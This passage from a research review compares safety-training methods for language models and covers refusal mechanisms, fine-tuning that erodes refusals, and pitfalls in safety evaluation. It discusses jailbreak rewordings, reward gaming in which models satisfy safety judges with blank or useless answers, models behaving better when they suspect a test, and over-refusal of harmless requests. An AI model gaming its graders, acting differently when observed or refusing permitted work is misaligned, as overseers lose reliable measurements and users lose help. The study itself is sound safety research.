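| None (base model) | – | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Mathematics | The correct answer | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Programming | Passing the test cases | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Following instructions | Meeting every stated constraint | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| General chat | A model's score for quality | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
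| All four | The reward for each task | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

The instruction-following model fulfilled 18.1% of harmful requests and the finished OLMo 3 Instruct model fulfilled 24.1%, even though the Instruct model had been through SFT and DPO with tens of thousands of safety prompts. The Instruct model did have the lower main unsafe rate.

The researchers recorded a response from every model to every request, so missing responses don't explain the differences. But their scoring rules counted empty responses as safe, so some of the responses scored as safe could be blank.

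A larger worry is that a response can be safe because it is useless. The instruction-following reward came from a program that checked whether a response met the prompt's constraints, so a response could earn the full reward without doing anything else the user wanted. A model trained this way might answer a harmful request with irrelevant text, and both judges would count that as safe. To find out, someone would have to read the responses or test whether the model still gives useful answers to harmless requests.

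The chat model shows the reverse problem. Its reward was a quality score that another language model, Qwen3-32B, gave each answer. *Olmo 3* lists no safety category among the prompts, but some came from real conversations with users and others from the SFT data for Tülu 3, which included safety prompts. If harmful requests remained in the sample, Qwen3-32B might have given higher scores to answers that complied. Even without such requests, training a model to satisfy users could make it more willing to help with anything.

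The comparison with the base model is uncertain because the researchers prompted that model in a different format. The differences between the RL-Zero models are more reliable. The instruction-following and chat models started from identical weights but ended 45 points apart on SORRY-Bench. The training algorithm had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so nothing in the objective kept the two models similar.

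A safety gain is hard to interpret without a carefully chosen control. If a new safety method brought the OLMo 3 base model's unsafe rate to 5%, that rate would be about 51 points lower than after chat training, 30 points lower than after mathematics training and only 5 points lower than after instruction-following training.

### What a placebo would look like

None of the RL-Zero models is a true placebo for safety training, because each learned something else. A placebo should use the same requests, responses and amount of training as safety training, and remove only the information about which responses are safer. The simplest way to do this is to assign the labels or rewards at random.

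For DPO, this should have no effect in theory. If a coin toss decides which response in each pair is better, the model learns that each wins half the time. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the best fit makes the two implied rewards equal:

β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) = β log(π(b)/π₀(b))

The ratio between the two responses' probabilities therefore stays the same as in the reference model. ORPO is different because it also trains the model to imitate whichever response the coin toss favours. If most responses in a dataset are safe, ORPO could make a model safer even with meaningless labels, as may have happened in Kyrychenko and colleagues' experiments.

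Random rewards sometimes improve a model, although in theory they shouldn't help in RLHF, because every response then has the same average reward and the best solution is the reference model itself. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to reason in computer code, which training made more frequent. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models.

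Improvement under random rewards is good evidence that training can select behavior the base model already has, since a random reward contains no information to learn from. Another possible explanation is that some models' pretraining data included the test questions, and almost any further training brings out the memorized answers. The Allen Institute checked for this by training the OLMo 3 base model with random rewards, and the model's scores stayed flat or fell.

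Researchers could run the same control for safety by testing a model trained with random rewards on the harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. If its unsafe rate also fell to about 10%, the instruction-following reward could not explain the low rate of the model trained with it. Researchers would need to repeat the test on several base models, because the mathematics results show that random rewards can help one model nearly as much as real ones and not help another at all.

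### Why the methods are still not interchangeable

The starting model can have a large effect on the result of safety training, and so can training that is not about safety. The choice of safety training method still matters, because a base model that can both refuse and comply can end up doing either, as the RL-Zero models did.

The effect of the base model can also depend on the training method. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the three base models finished 27 points apart on StrongREJECT after plain SFT but less than four points apart after ORPO. *Beyond SFT* likewise reports that reinforcement learning improved safety more consistently across different models than SFT did. A study that used only SFT could therefore make the base model seem much more important than a study that used only ORPO.

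*Olmo 3* includes a cleaner comparison of two methods, though it concerns reasoning and general ability, not safety. The Allen Institute took an SFT checkpoint and trained it further with SFT on answers written by Qwen3-32B, which lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO from the same checkpoint raised the score to 72.9, using the same answers as the preferred responses and those of a much smaller Qwen model as the rejected ones. The developers think imitating the preferred answers did harm because they were weaker than what the model had already learned from, but that the difference between a good answer and a poor one still indicated how to improve, which plain SFT cannot use.

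## Do equal scores mean the models are the same inside?

If safety training mostly brings out behaviour the base model already has, different methods might all activate the same internal mechanism. Safety scores can't show whether this happens, because they measure only what a model writes. Researchers have therefore looked inside models trained by different methods.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

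A language model passes text through a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer has two kinds of component that add to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, and MLPs, which consist of many simple units called neurons, process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word.

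To find out how a model represents refusal, researchers record its activations on many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They call the difference a **refusal direction**. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (4, 0), because only the first activation differs on average between the two kinds of prompt. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which adding such a direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

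Researchers compare two models' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A refusal direction doesn't show which parts of the network produce a refusal. For that, researchers swap activations, a technique known as **activation patching**. They run the model on a harmful prompt, but replace the activations at one layer or component with those from a harmless prompt. They then check how far the model has moved from refusing towards complying. If the score is the model's preference for a refusing word over a complying one, the effect of the swap is:

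(score after the swap − score on the harmful prompt) / (score on the harmless prompt − score on the harmful prompt)

For example, if the score is 4 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless prompt and −2 after the swap, the effect is (−2 − 4)/(−4 − 4), or 0.75. That part of the network then accounts for most of the difference between refusing and complying.

Large effects from replacing activations in the last layers are weak evidence that a decision arose there. The model chooses its next word from the final layer's output, so replacing all of that output changes the choice almost completely, wherever in the network the decision arose.

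### The case for a shared mechanism

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Jain and colleagues in 2024. They trained a very small language model on an artificial language, which let them control exactly what made a request unsafe. Each input combined an operation with something to perform it on, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb", and neither part was unsafe by itself. They taught the model to follow instructions, then trained copies by SFT, DPO or unlearning to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" symbol.

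Each method changed the MLP weights slightly. If W stands for the old weights of an MLP layer, ΔW for the change, and a for the activations that enter the layer, the trained layer computes:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer worked much as before. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and pointed in directions that the old weights hardly used. Safe and unsafe inputs therefore ended up in separate clusters. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT.

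This suggests that the methods differed mainly in strength, and an experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this directly. They multiplied SFT's weight change (ΔW) by a number greater than 1, without further training. The SFT model became harder to attack and still handled safe inputs well. Successful attacks worked because they produced activations like those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them.

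But the similarity may come from the task. Every method trained the model to give the same one-symbol answer to the same inputs, which left little room for different solutions. Real refusals vary, and a developer may also want a model to explain itself or offer a safer alternative. Jain and colleagues also checked their findings on Llama-2 and Llama-3, but they compared Meta's pretrained models with its finished chat models. Those pairs differ by all of Meta's post-training, so comparing them can't show whether SFT and DPO have the same effect in a large model.

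Later work also casts doubt on the idea that safety training makes a small, specialised change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested an earlier explanation that DPO makes a model less toxic by quietening a few "toxic neurons". In four models, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxic text to their post-DPO values and left the rest of the model as it was before DPO. This reproduced about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

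The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxic text and the rest moved it towards toxic text, so DPO's effect was the net result. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxic text, toxicity fell by more than it had under DPO in two models and by nearly as much in the other two. This shows that the widespread shifts are strong enough to explain DPO's effect, though a large drop was expected because the test left out the neurons that pushed the other way.

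Jain and colleagues were right that the weights change only a little, but a small change can alter activity throughout the network. Yang and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't show whether SFT produces the same pattern. They also measured offensive language, not refusals.

### The case for different mechanisms

Nguyen and colleagues compared the refusal directions of models they had trained by SFT, SFT on written reasoning, and ORPO, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for SFT on written reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers. All three methods also moved the direction away from the base model's.

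They then swapped activations to find the components with the largest effects on refusal. The table summarises the results.

| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head, which works against refusal | One late MLP, which promotes refusal | Several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Many components, with similar effects | A few late MLPs, some for refusal and some against | Many components, with similar effects |
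| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs, which promote refusal | A late MLP, which works against refusal | Late MLPs, which promote refusal |

The mechanism clearly depends on the model as well as the method. SFT relied on an attention head in Llama, a wide spread of components in Gemma and MLPs in Qwen. A researcher who studied only Qwen might conclude that all three methods act through MLPs, but in Llama each method seemed to have its own mechanism. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also found a large role for MLPs by transplanting weights between base and aligned versions of the same models. Neither that comparison nor Jain and colleagues' check on Llama can show how the methods differ from one another.

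The internal similarity between SFT and ORPO may exist because ORPO includes SFT. Even so, attacks on Llama succeeded far more often after SFT than after ORPO. Qwen's ORPO and reasoning models had similar StrongREJECT scores but different refusal directions. So similar scores don't reliably indicate similar internals, or vice versa.

It is less certain that reasoning creates a new mechanism. The reasoning models for Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, and Nguyen and colleagues had to remove it to identify refusals. A model that is about to start reasoning may have different activations from one that is about to refuse, even if refusal eventually works the same way in both. But Llama's reasoning model often refused direct requests without writing any reasoning first, and its refusal direction still differed from the other two, which weakens this objection but doesn't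 remove it.

Chance may also explain some of the differences. The refusal directions hardly changed when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, except in some of Qwen's earlier layers, so the choice of prompts isn't the cause. The ranking of components was much less stable for Gemma's SFT and ORPO models, as expected when many components have similar effects. For 18 of the 256 harmless prompts, the same Gemma ORPO model refused in one run but not in the other. All the training runs used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much results normally vary between training runs of the same method.

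Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether adding the refusal direction to the models' activations, a technique called steering, would make them refuse more. Even moderate steering cut Llama's scores on a general knowledge test from around 30% to 4% or less with all three training methods. Gemma's scores stayed roughly constant even under stronger steering, whichever method was used. How far refusal can be adjusted without damaging other abilities therefore seems to depend more on the base model than on the training method.

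### Does safety have its own place in the weights?

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training moves a model's weights in a few identifiable directions. If so, a developer could protect those directions and let later training change everything else. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. They then trained the aligned models further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers. Both kinds of training changed the weights about equally along the top directions. If those directions were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should have changed the weights along them more.

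The top directions affected mathematical ability as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each new change that lay along the top quarter of directions, and compared this with keeping the part along a random quarter. For the smallest Qwen model trained on mathematics, the top quarter gave a mathematics score of 53%, compared with 50% for the random quarter. When the model was trained on harmful answers, the top quarter gave a harmfulness score of 1.80, compared with 1.65, on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the top directions from a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers reduced both its harmfulness and its mathematical ability.

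They also compared the changes with each other and found the greatest overlap between harmful training and mathematics. One would instead expect safety training and harmful training to act on the same directions, since one undoes the other.

Most of these aligned models had been through a developer's full post-training, which teaches much more than safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers, and got similar results. This check is weaker than it sounds because the fine-tuning had not made those models very safe, and a model that has learned little about safety may not have a safety subspace. The harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version.

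The results were the same for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for safety with DPO. So neither SFT nor DPO seems to confine safety to its own part of the weights, at least in small models. The two methods may still work differently, because safety can be mixed with other abilities in many ways.

Ponkshe and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible with the existence of refusal directions. Researchers can often find a direction in a particular model that strongly affects refusal, but that direction may also affect other behavior, and it may stop working after more training. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only for linear subspaces, so safety could still be separate in some nonlinear way.

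### Equal today, different after more training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, such as answering questions about their products. This can weaken refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Two models with the same safety score may therefore have quite different scores after this fine-tuning.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They left one unchanged, gave another extra SFT on 256 safety examples, and gave the third extra SFT on about 10,000. They then trained each version on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, either by changing all the weights or by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The table shows the attack success rates.

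| Extra safety training | Before | After changing all weights | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |

Both versions with extra safety training started with perfect scores but ended 26 points apart after the same 100 examples. The version with 256 safety examples became less safe than the one with none, although it had started out safer. On a Qwen model, the gap between the two versions with extra safety training was only five points.

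The full-weight training went through the 100 examples five times and lowered the Llama versions' scores on a test of general knowledge by 13 to 16 points. With LoRA, general knowledge barely changed and safety fell much less, so the damage depends heavily on how the later training is done.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples. After the ordinary training, harmful prompts still produced a refusal signal that grew through the later layers, but a signal to comply now outweighed it. They concluded that the model could still recognise harmful requests and had lost only the link from recognition to refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

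Fast recovery is weak evidence that the old mechanism survived, because models learn fixed answers quickly anyway. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a model to answer harmful prompts with an unrelated sentence. It learned this in roughly 100 training steps, about as many as it took to learn a stock refusal.

In another, more informative test, Guo and colleagues made the damaged models begin every response with an apology, without changing any weights. Attack success fell to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples but only to 34.9% in the model trained on 256. An apology would probably make any model refuse more often, but both models received the same one, so more of the effect of safety training apparently survived the damage in the model with the larger safety dataset.

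Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether the wording of the safety examples affects how long safety lasts. They trained three base models by SFT on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The answers to the harmful requests were one of three kinds: stock refusals, the usual responses of an instruction-tuned model, or "natural" responses that explain what is harmful about the particular request. They then trained each model on another 10,000 ordinary requests. The table gives the share of harmful responses before and after this second step.

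| Base model | Stock refusals | Usual responses | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

The models trained on natural responses were the safest at both measurements. Their better final result is only partly due to safety lasting longer, because they also started out safer. In Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 percentage points with natural responses and by 26 with stock refusals. The evidence against stock refusals is more consistent, because the harmful share rose more with them than with the usual responses in all three models.

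Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues think stock refusals are fragile because they are unlike anything else the model would write and have little to do with the request. The training signal partly supports this. On the same prompts, a stock refusal and an arbitrary fixed sentence both required changes to the weights about seven or eight times as large as natural responses did. But natural responses differ from stock refusals in length, familiarity and relevance to the request, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

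The researchers also tested DPO on three instruction-tuned models. Choosing preference pairs that favoured natural, helpful responses made the final models slightly safer, by about two to four points. So the choice of responses seems to affect lasting safety under both SFT and DPO, though much less under DPO in these experiments. The experiments can't show which method's safety lasts longer, because the SFT and DPO runs used different starting models and different data.

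A single safety test can be misleading. After DPO on the standard preference pairs, Mistral gave harmful responses to 0.06% of requests and Vicuna, another small chat model, to 7.6%. After the same further training on ordinary requests, those rates rose to 75% for Mistral and 49% for Vicuna. Both models had learned safety by the same method from the same dataset, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from how they responded to that training.

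## Can current safety tests tell the methods apart?

Mistral and Vicuna swapped places because further training had changed the models. Even when models have not changed, a test can mislead by giving two methods the same score when one is safer, or different scores when they are equally safe.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

When every method brings the unsafe rate close to zero, a test can't show whether one method is better than another. This is called a **floor effect**. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found one in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they tested 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on harmful requests wrapped in a well-known role-play prompt. Eleven models refused every request, so the test could not rank those eleven. When the researchers averaged the results over three such prompts, no model had a perfect score.

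The averaged scores also agreed better with AgentHarm, a test in which a model with tools can carry out harmful tasks. Adjusted for general knowledge, the rank correlation between the two tests rose from 0.50 to 0.72, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. With only 19 models, part of that rise could be chance.

Harder requests can reverse how models rank on safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and VibeThinker-3B fulfilled 38.5%. The researchers then reworded the requests in 20 styles. Under the style that worked best against each model, Qwen fulfilled 91.5% and VibeThinker 58.8%. Some of VibeThinker's apparent resistance may be a lack of ability, since a model can't fulfil an encoded request it can't decode.

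A test can't distinguish training methods well if its attacks nearly always work or nearly always fail. The most effective attack styles succeeded against Qwen3 models 93% to 99% of the time, which leaves little room for differences in training to affect the results.

An unsafe rate can also mislead when reported without an over-refusal rate, because a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. In early reinforcement learning runs that Kim and colleagues trained on only harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the models began to refuse harmless requests too. Kim and colleagues point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could satisfy a safety reward with a blank response or an irrelevant remark about cocktails.

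Some tests have the same flaw in their scoring. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records it catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues found that this score beats those of five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

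The experiment that restored VibeThinker's safety with 30 prompts also did not measure over-refusal in the finished model, although its training reward penalised refusals of harmless requests. The researchers did test the model on 32 harmless requests, but they counted refusals as safe, and 15 of those requests had been in the training set. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer.

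### Different scores from the same weights

Many of the differences between methods are only a few percentage points. On StrongREJECT, for example, Qwen3-8B's results after SFT and after ORPO differed by 3.6 points. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode can change the unsafe rate by at least as much, without any training.

| Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
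| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |

The change at 8 billion parameters could be chance, but the other three are statistically significant. These figures cover only the final answers. When the judge also checked the reasoning, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points. Comparing plain SFT with SFT on written reasoning therefore mixes two effects, because the second model learned from different examples and also thinks before it answers.

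A score can change even when every setting stays the same. The researchers tested four versions of VibeThinker-3B twice, collecting one answer per request and having the model pick its most probable next word each time. The version trained with GRPO had an unsafe rate three points above the original model's in the first test and 5.5 points below it in the second. Tiny rounding differences in the computation had probably changed a word partway through many answers, which changed everything after it. With eight answers to each of the 200 requests, the GRPO version and the original were 0.2 points apart. Anyone who ran just one of the first two tests could have wrongly concluded that GRPO made the model safer or less safe.

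Missing answers create a similar problem. VibeThinker-3B finished its answer to only 765 of 1,200 requests from AILuminate. Of the finished answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but the unsafe rate would have been 11.7% if the researchers had counted every missing answer as safe. Under that rule, a method that makes a model ramble until it reaches its length limit could look like a safety improvement.

### How far to trust the judge

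In the VibeThinker experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 graded responses during training and then judged the finished models using a simplified version of the same instructions. A model trained this way can learn to give answers that Opus accepts, including any harmful ones that Opus tends to miss, and this would appear in the test results as a safety gain. Models trained with evolution strategies had more opportunity to learn this, because they received about 3,000 grades for each training prompt, compared with about 19 for GRPO. The comparison between evolution strategies with and without the pull towards the starting weights is more trustworthy, because both versions received the same number of grades from the same judge.

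Judges differ in strictness. On a shared set of responses, Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. These differences would matter little if every judge ranked the models in the same order. The researchers report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges, but the judges don't all agree on the order of the three OLMo 3 checkpoints for which the researchers give figures.

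| Checkpoint | Haiku | GPT | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning on general chat | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Haiku rated the base model much less safe after chat training, while the other two judges rated it slightly safer. SORRY-Bench's own judge agreed with Haiku, and Opus declined to grade some of the most sensitive material, so its figures may cover a milder set of responses. Even so, the choice of judge can determine whether a kind of training appears to help or harm safety.

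*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* checked its judge against expert annotators, who used the judge's criteria to rate 1,920 answers on safety and four other qualities. They agreed with the judge 84.8% of the time on whether a refusal offered useful guidance, less often than on safety. The reward in the PPO run came from a separate model, so PPO could not have learned this judge's particular blind spots.

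That is much better evidence than agreement between two language models, but it doesn't make every gap in the study reliable. PPO and DPO were only about two points apart on DataAdvisor, which is too close for a judge that disagrees with people about safety in 1.6% of cases to tell which is safer. The judge can easily separate both methods from ORPO, which gave harmful help half the time.

### When a safety score measures capability

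A model may also score better on a safety test simply because it has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting general progress as progress in safety. To find out which tests allow this, they combined each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then calculated how closely each safety test tracked that score.

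Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. For tests of resistance to attack, the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack.

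Later results suggest that even the direction of this relationship depends on which models researchers include. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between general knowledge and resistance to attack in 21 models, but 0.34 in an expanded set of 41. For avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, the correlation went from −0.44 to −0.16 with a similar expansion. Capability therefore poorly explains most of the attack success rates in comparisons of training methods, though it could easily explain a gain on ETHICS or TruthfulQA.

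Starting every method from the same model removes most of the remaining problem, but training can change a model's abilities. For example, Qwen3-14B lost much of its programming ability when Zhang and colleagues trained it on a stock refusal. A model that has lost abilities may attempt a harmful task and fail.

AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that fails at the task counts as safe. Wang, Han and colleagues ran three agent-safety tests on 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it was second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data it read, and in R-Judge it labelled 96% of the harmless records as unsafe.

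### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test than it would in ordinary use. This matters most for misalignment rates, because a scenario that gives the model both a motive and an opportunity for blackmail can look staged.

Suppose two methods produce models that misbehave in 2% and 20% of real situations of a certain kind. In the test, both models suspect an evaluation 95% of the time and behave perfectly whenever they do. Their measured misalignment rates are then 0.1% and 1%. In a test with 100 scenarios, the first model would probably misbehave in none and the second in one or none, so two very different methods would look alike.

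Suspicion can also create a false difference between methods. If two models misbehave 20% of the time when they don't suspect a test and never when they do, but one suspects a test in 95% of scenarios and the other in 50%, their measured rates are 1% and 10%. The first method has made its model better at recognising tests but no safer. Training on scenarios that resemble the test could have this effect.

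In Google DeepMind's experiment, the SFT-only and production versions of Gemini showed signs of test awareness about equally often, so test awareness is less likely to have created a difference between their results. It could still have masked a real difference if both versions behaved differently than they would have outside a test.

Measuring suspicion is harder when the methods differ in how much the model writes. A model trained on written reasoning may state its suspicion before it answers, while a model trained by plain SFT may give only the answer. The first will look more aware of the test even if both detected the same clues.

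### Well-tuned methods against neglected ones

In machine learning, one likely cause of an allegiance effect is unequal tuning. Researchers may try dozens of settings for their own method, then run the competing methods with a few settings or with values copied from another paper.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β, then rated the results on the Elo scale. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point improvement over SFT. The worst combinations left the model below its SFT starting point, so a poor choice of these two settings alone could make DPO look useless.

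Results also depend on what researchers tune for. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning at a learning rate five times the one that gave the best conversations. By the same logic, a baseline tuned for helpfulness may be at a disadvantage in a safety test against a method tuned for safety.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and seven related methods using the same data and similar hyperparameter searches, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. Four of the methods, including DPO and ORPO, learn from the difference between a better and a worse answer. The other four separately make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

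On Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Llama-3.1-8B won 2.6% of comparisons after SFT alone. DPO raised this to 19.0%, and the other three methods in its group reached 19.1% to 21.5%, with margins of error of about two points. The four methods in the second group reached 13.5% to 17.3%. Most of the advantages over DPO claimed by the methods' inventors disappeared, but the gap between the groups remained. Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between the groups on an easy summarisation task, where nearly every method won over 90% of comparisons, or with a smaller model on the harder data. The methods differed only at intermediate difficulty, which matches the pattern with attacks that always fail or always work.

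The results for ORPO help explain why its ranking varies so much between studies. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test of helpfulness, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Starting model | Imitates preferred answers as well | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Base model | Yes | 14.8% |
| ORPO | SFT model | Yes | 13.4% |
| ORPO | SFT model | No | 24.1% |
| DPO | SFT model | No | 23.4% |

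The first row is ORPO as originally proposed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* ranked ORPO last of four methods in safety, but it seems to have used the arrangement in the second row, the weakest of the three. The third row matches DPO but is arguably a different method. An ORPO run that has learned little from its preference data is unlikely to have learned much about refusing, even though helpfulness may not predict safety here.

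Researchers have found the same pattern in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated recent methods under a common standard and found that many reported gains did not hold up well against carefully tuned baselines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that the choice among DPO variants matters far less than the initial model and the data. Both works concern general ability more than safety, so the advantages claimed for safety methods could shrink by more or by less.

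The VibeThinker experiment suggests that gaps between methods might shrink with more training data. The researchers tried GRPO with six sizes of training set, and the unsafe rate was still falling at the largest. It was 17.4% with 500 prompts, 16.6% with 800 and 15.2% with 1,000. More prompts might have narrowed GRPO's gap with the researchers' own method, which reached 9.9%.

Extra tuning for a new method can be fair. People have used DPO for years and know roughly which settings work, but those for a new method still have to be found. If both methods got the same number of trials, DPO would still benefit from everyone's earlier searches. A new method could score far lower without enough tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ASFT, adjusting β alone raised its win rate on summarisation by 43 points, so a researcher who had left β at its default would have dismissed the method.

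This defence is weaker if the known settings for DPO don't carry over to new models, and Mahadik and colleagues found that they often don't. The best settings changed with model size and preference data. Saving compute is also a weak reason to copy known settings, since the first 20% to 30% of a training run was often enough to show which settings were promising.

A new method can also be easier to tune, which is a real advantage. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), DPO and two of its variants had nearly identical scores at their best settings, but DPO's score fell much more than the others' when the settings were good but not the best. A developer who can do only a few training runs might reasonably prefer one of the variants.

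## How should an ablation that attributes safety gains be built?

To find out which parts of safety training make a model safer, a research group would have to train many copies of the same base model, each with a different combination of those parts, and compare them on tests chosen beforehand. The group could answer much of the question with a few hundred fine-tuning runs on models of about 8 billion parameters.

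### Five components, each with a placebo

The group could vary five components, each with an active version and a placebo version that involves the same amount of training but no safety content.

| Component | Active version | Placebo version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety demonstrations | SFT includes 5,000 harmful requests with safe answers | SFT includes 5,000 more ordinary requests instead |
| Reasons in the responses | SFT answers explain why they are the right response | SFT answers contain equally long factual detail |
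| Preference pairs | DPO on pairs in which one answer is safer | DPO on pairs in which one answer is clearer or more accurate |
| Written principles | Before SFT, training on documents about a constitution | Training on equally long documents about something else |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for safe answers and for helpful ones | Rewards for helpful answers to ordinary requests |

An arm is a set of models trained the same way, and models in the placebo arm get all five placebos. Measuring gains against this arm instead of the base model excludes any improvement that all assistant training would have produced.

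Reasons have to be attached to answers, so in arms without safety demonstrations they would accompany ordinary answers. A benefit that depends on safety answers would then appear as an interaction between reasons and safety demonstrations. Written principles could also guide the judge that labels the preference pairs, as in Constitutional AI, but this would have no effect in arms without safety pairs or safety rewards.

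The placebo arm's training data contains no harmful requests, so this arm can't separate the effect of good answers from the effect of seeing such requests. It would help to add an arm that uses the real preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts but assigns labels and rewards at random. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used this kind of control when they trained a model to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning cut the share of answers without the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards changed nothing, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra training.

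A placebo can easily leave some safety content in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) replaced the safety examples in an SFT dataset with others, then found that about 4% of the examples in the later DPO stage still matched the removed prompts. A group running such an ablation would have to search every training stage for leftover safety content. A placebo can also differ from the original data in more than the factor being tested. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares training on long reasoning with training on ordinary mathematics solutions, and acknowledges that the two datasets differ in source and format as well as in reasoning.

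### What to hold fixed

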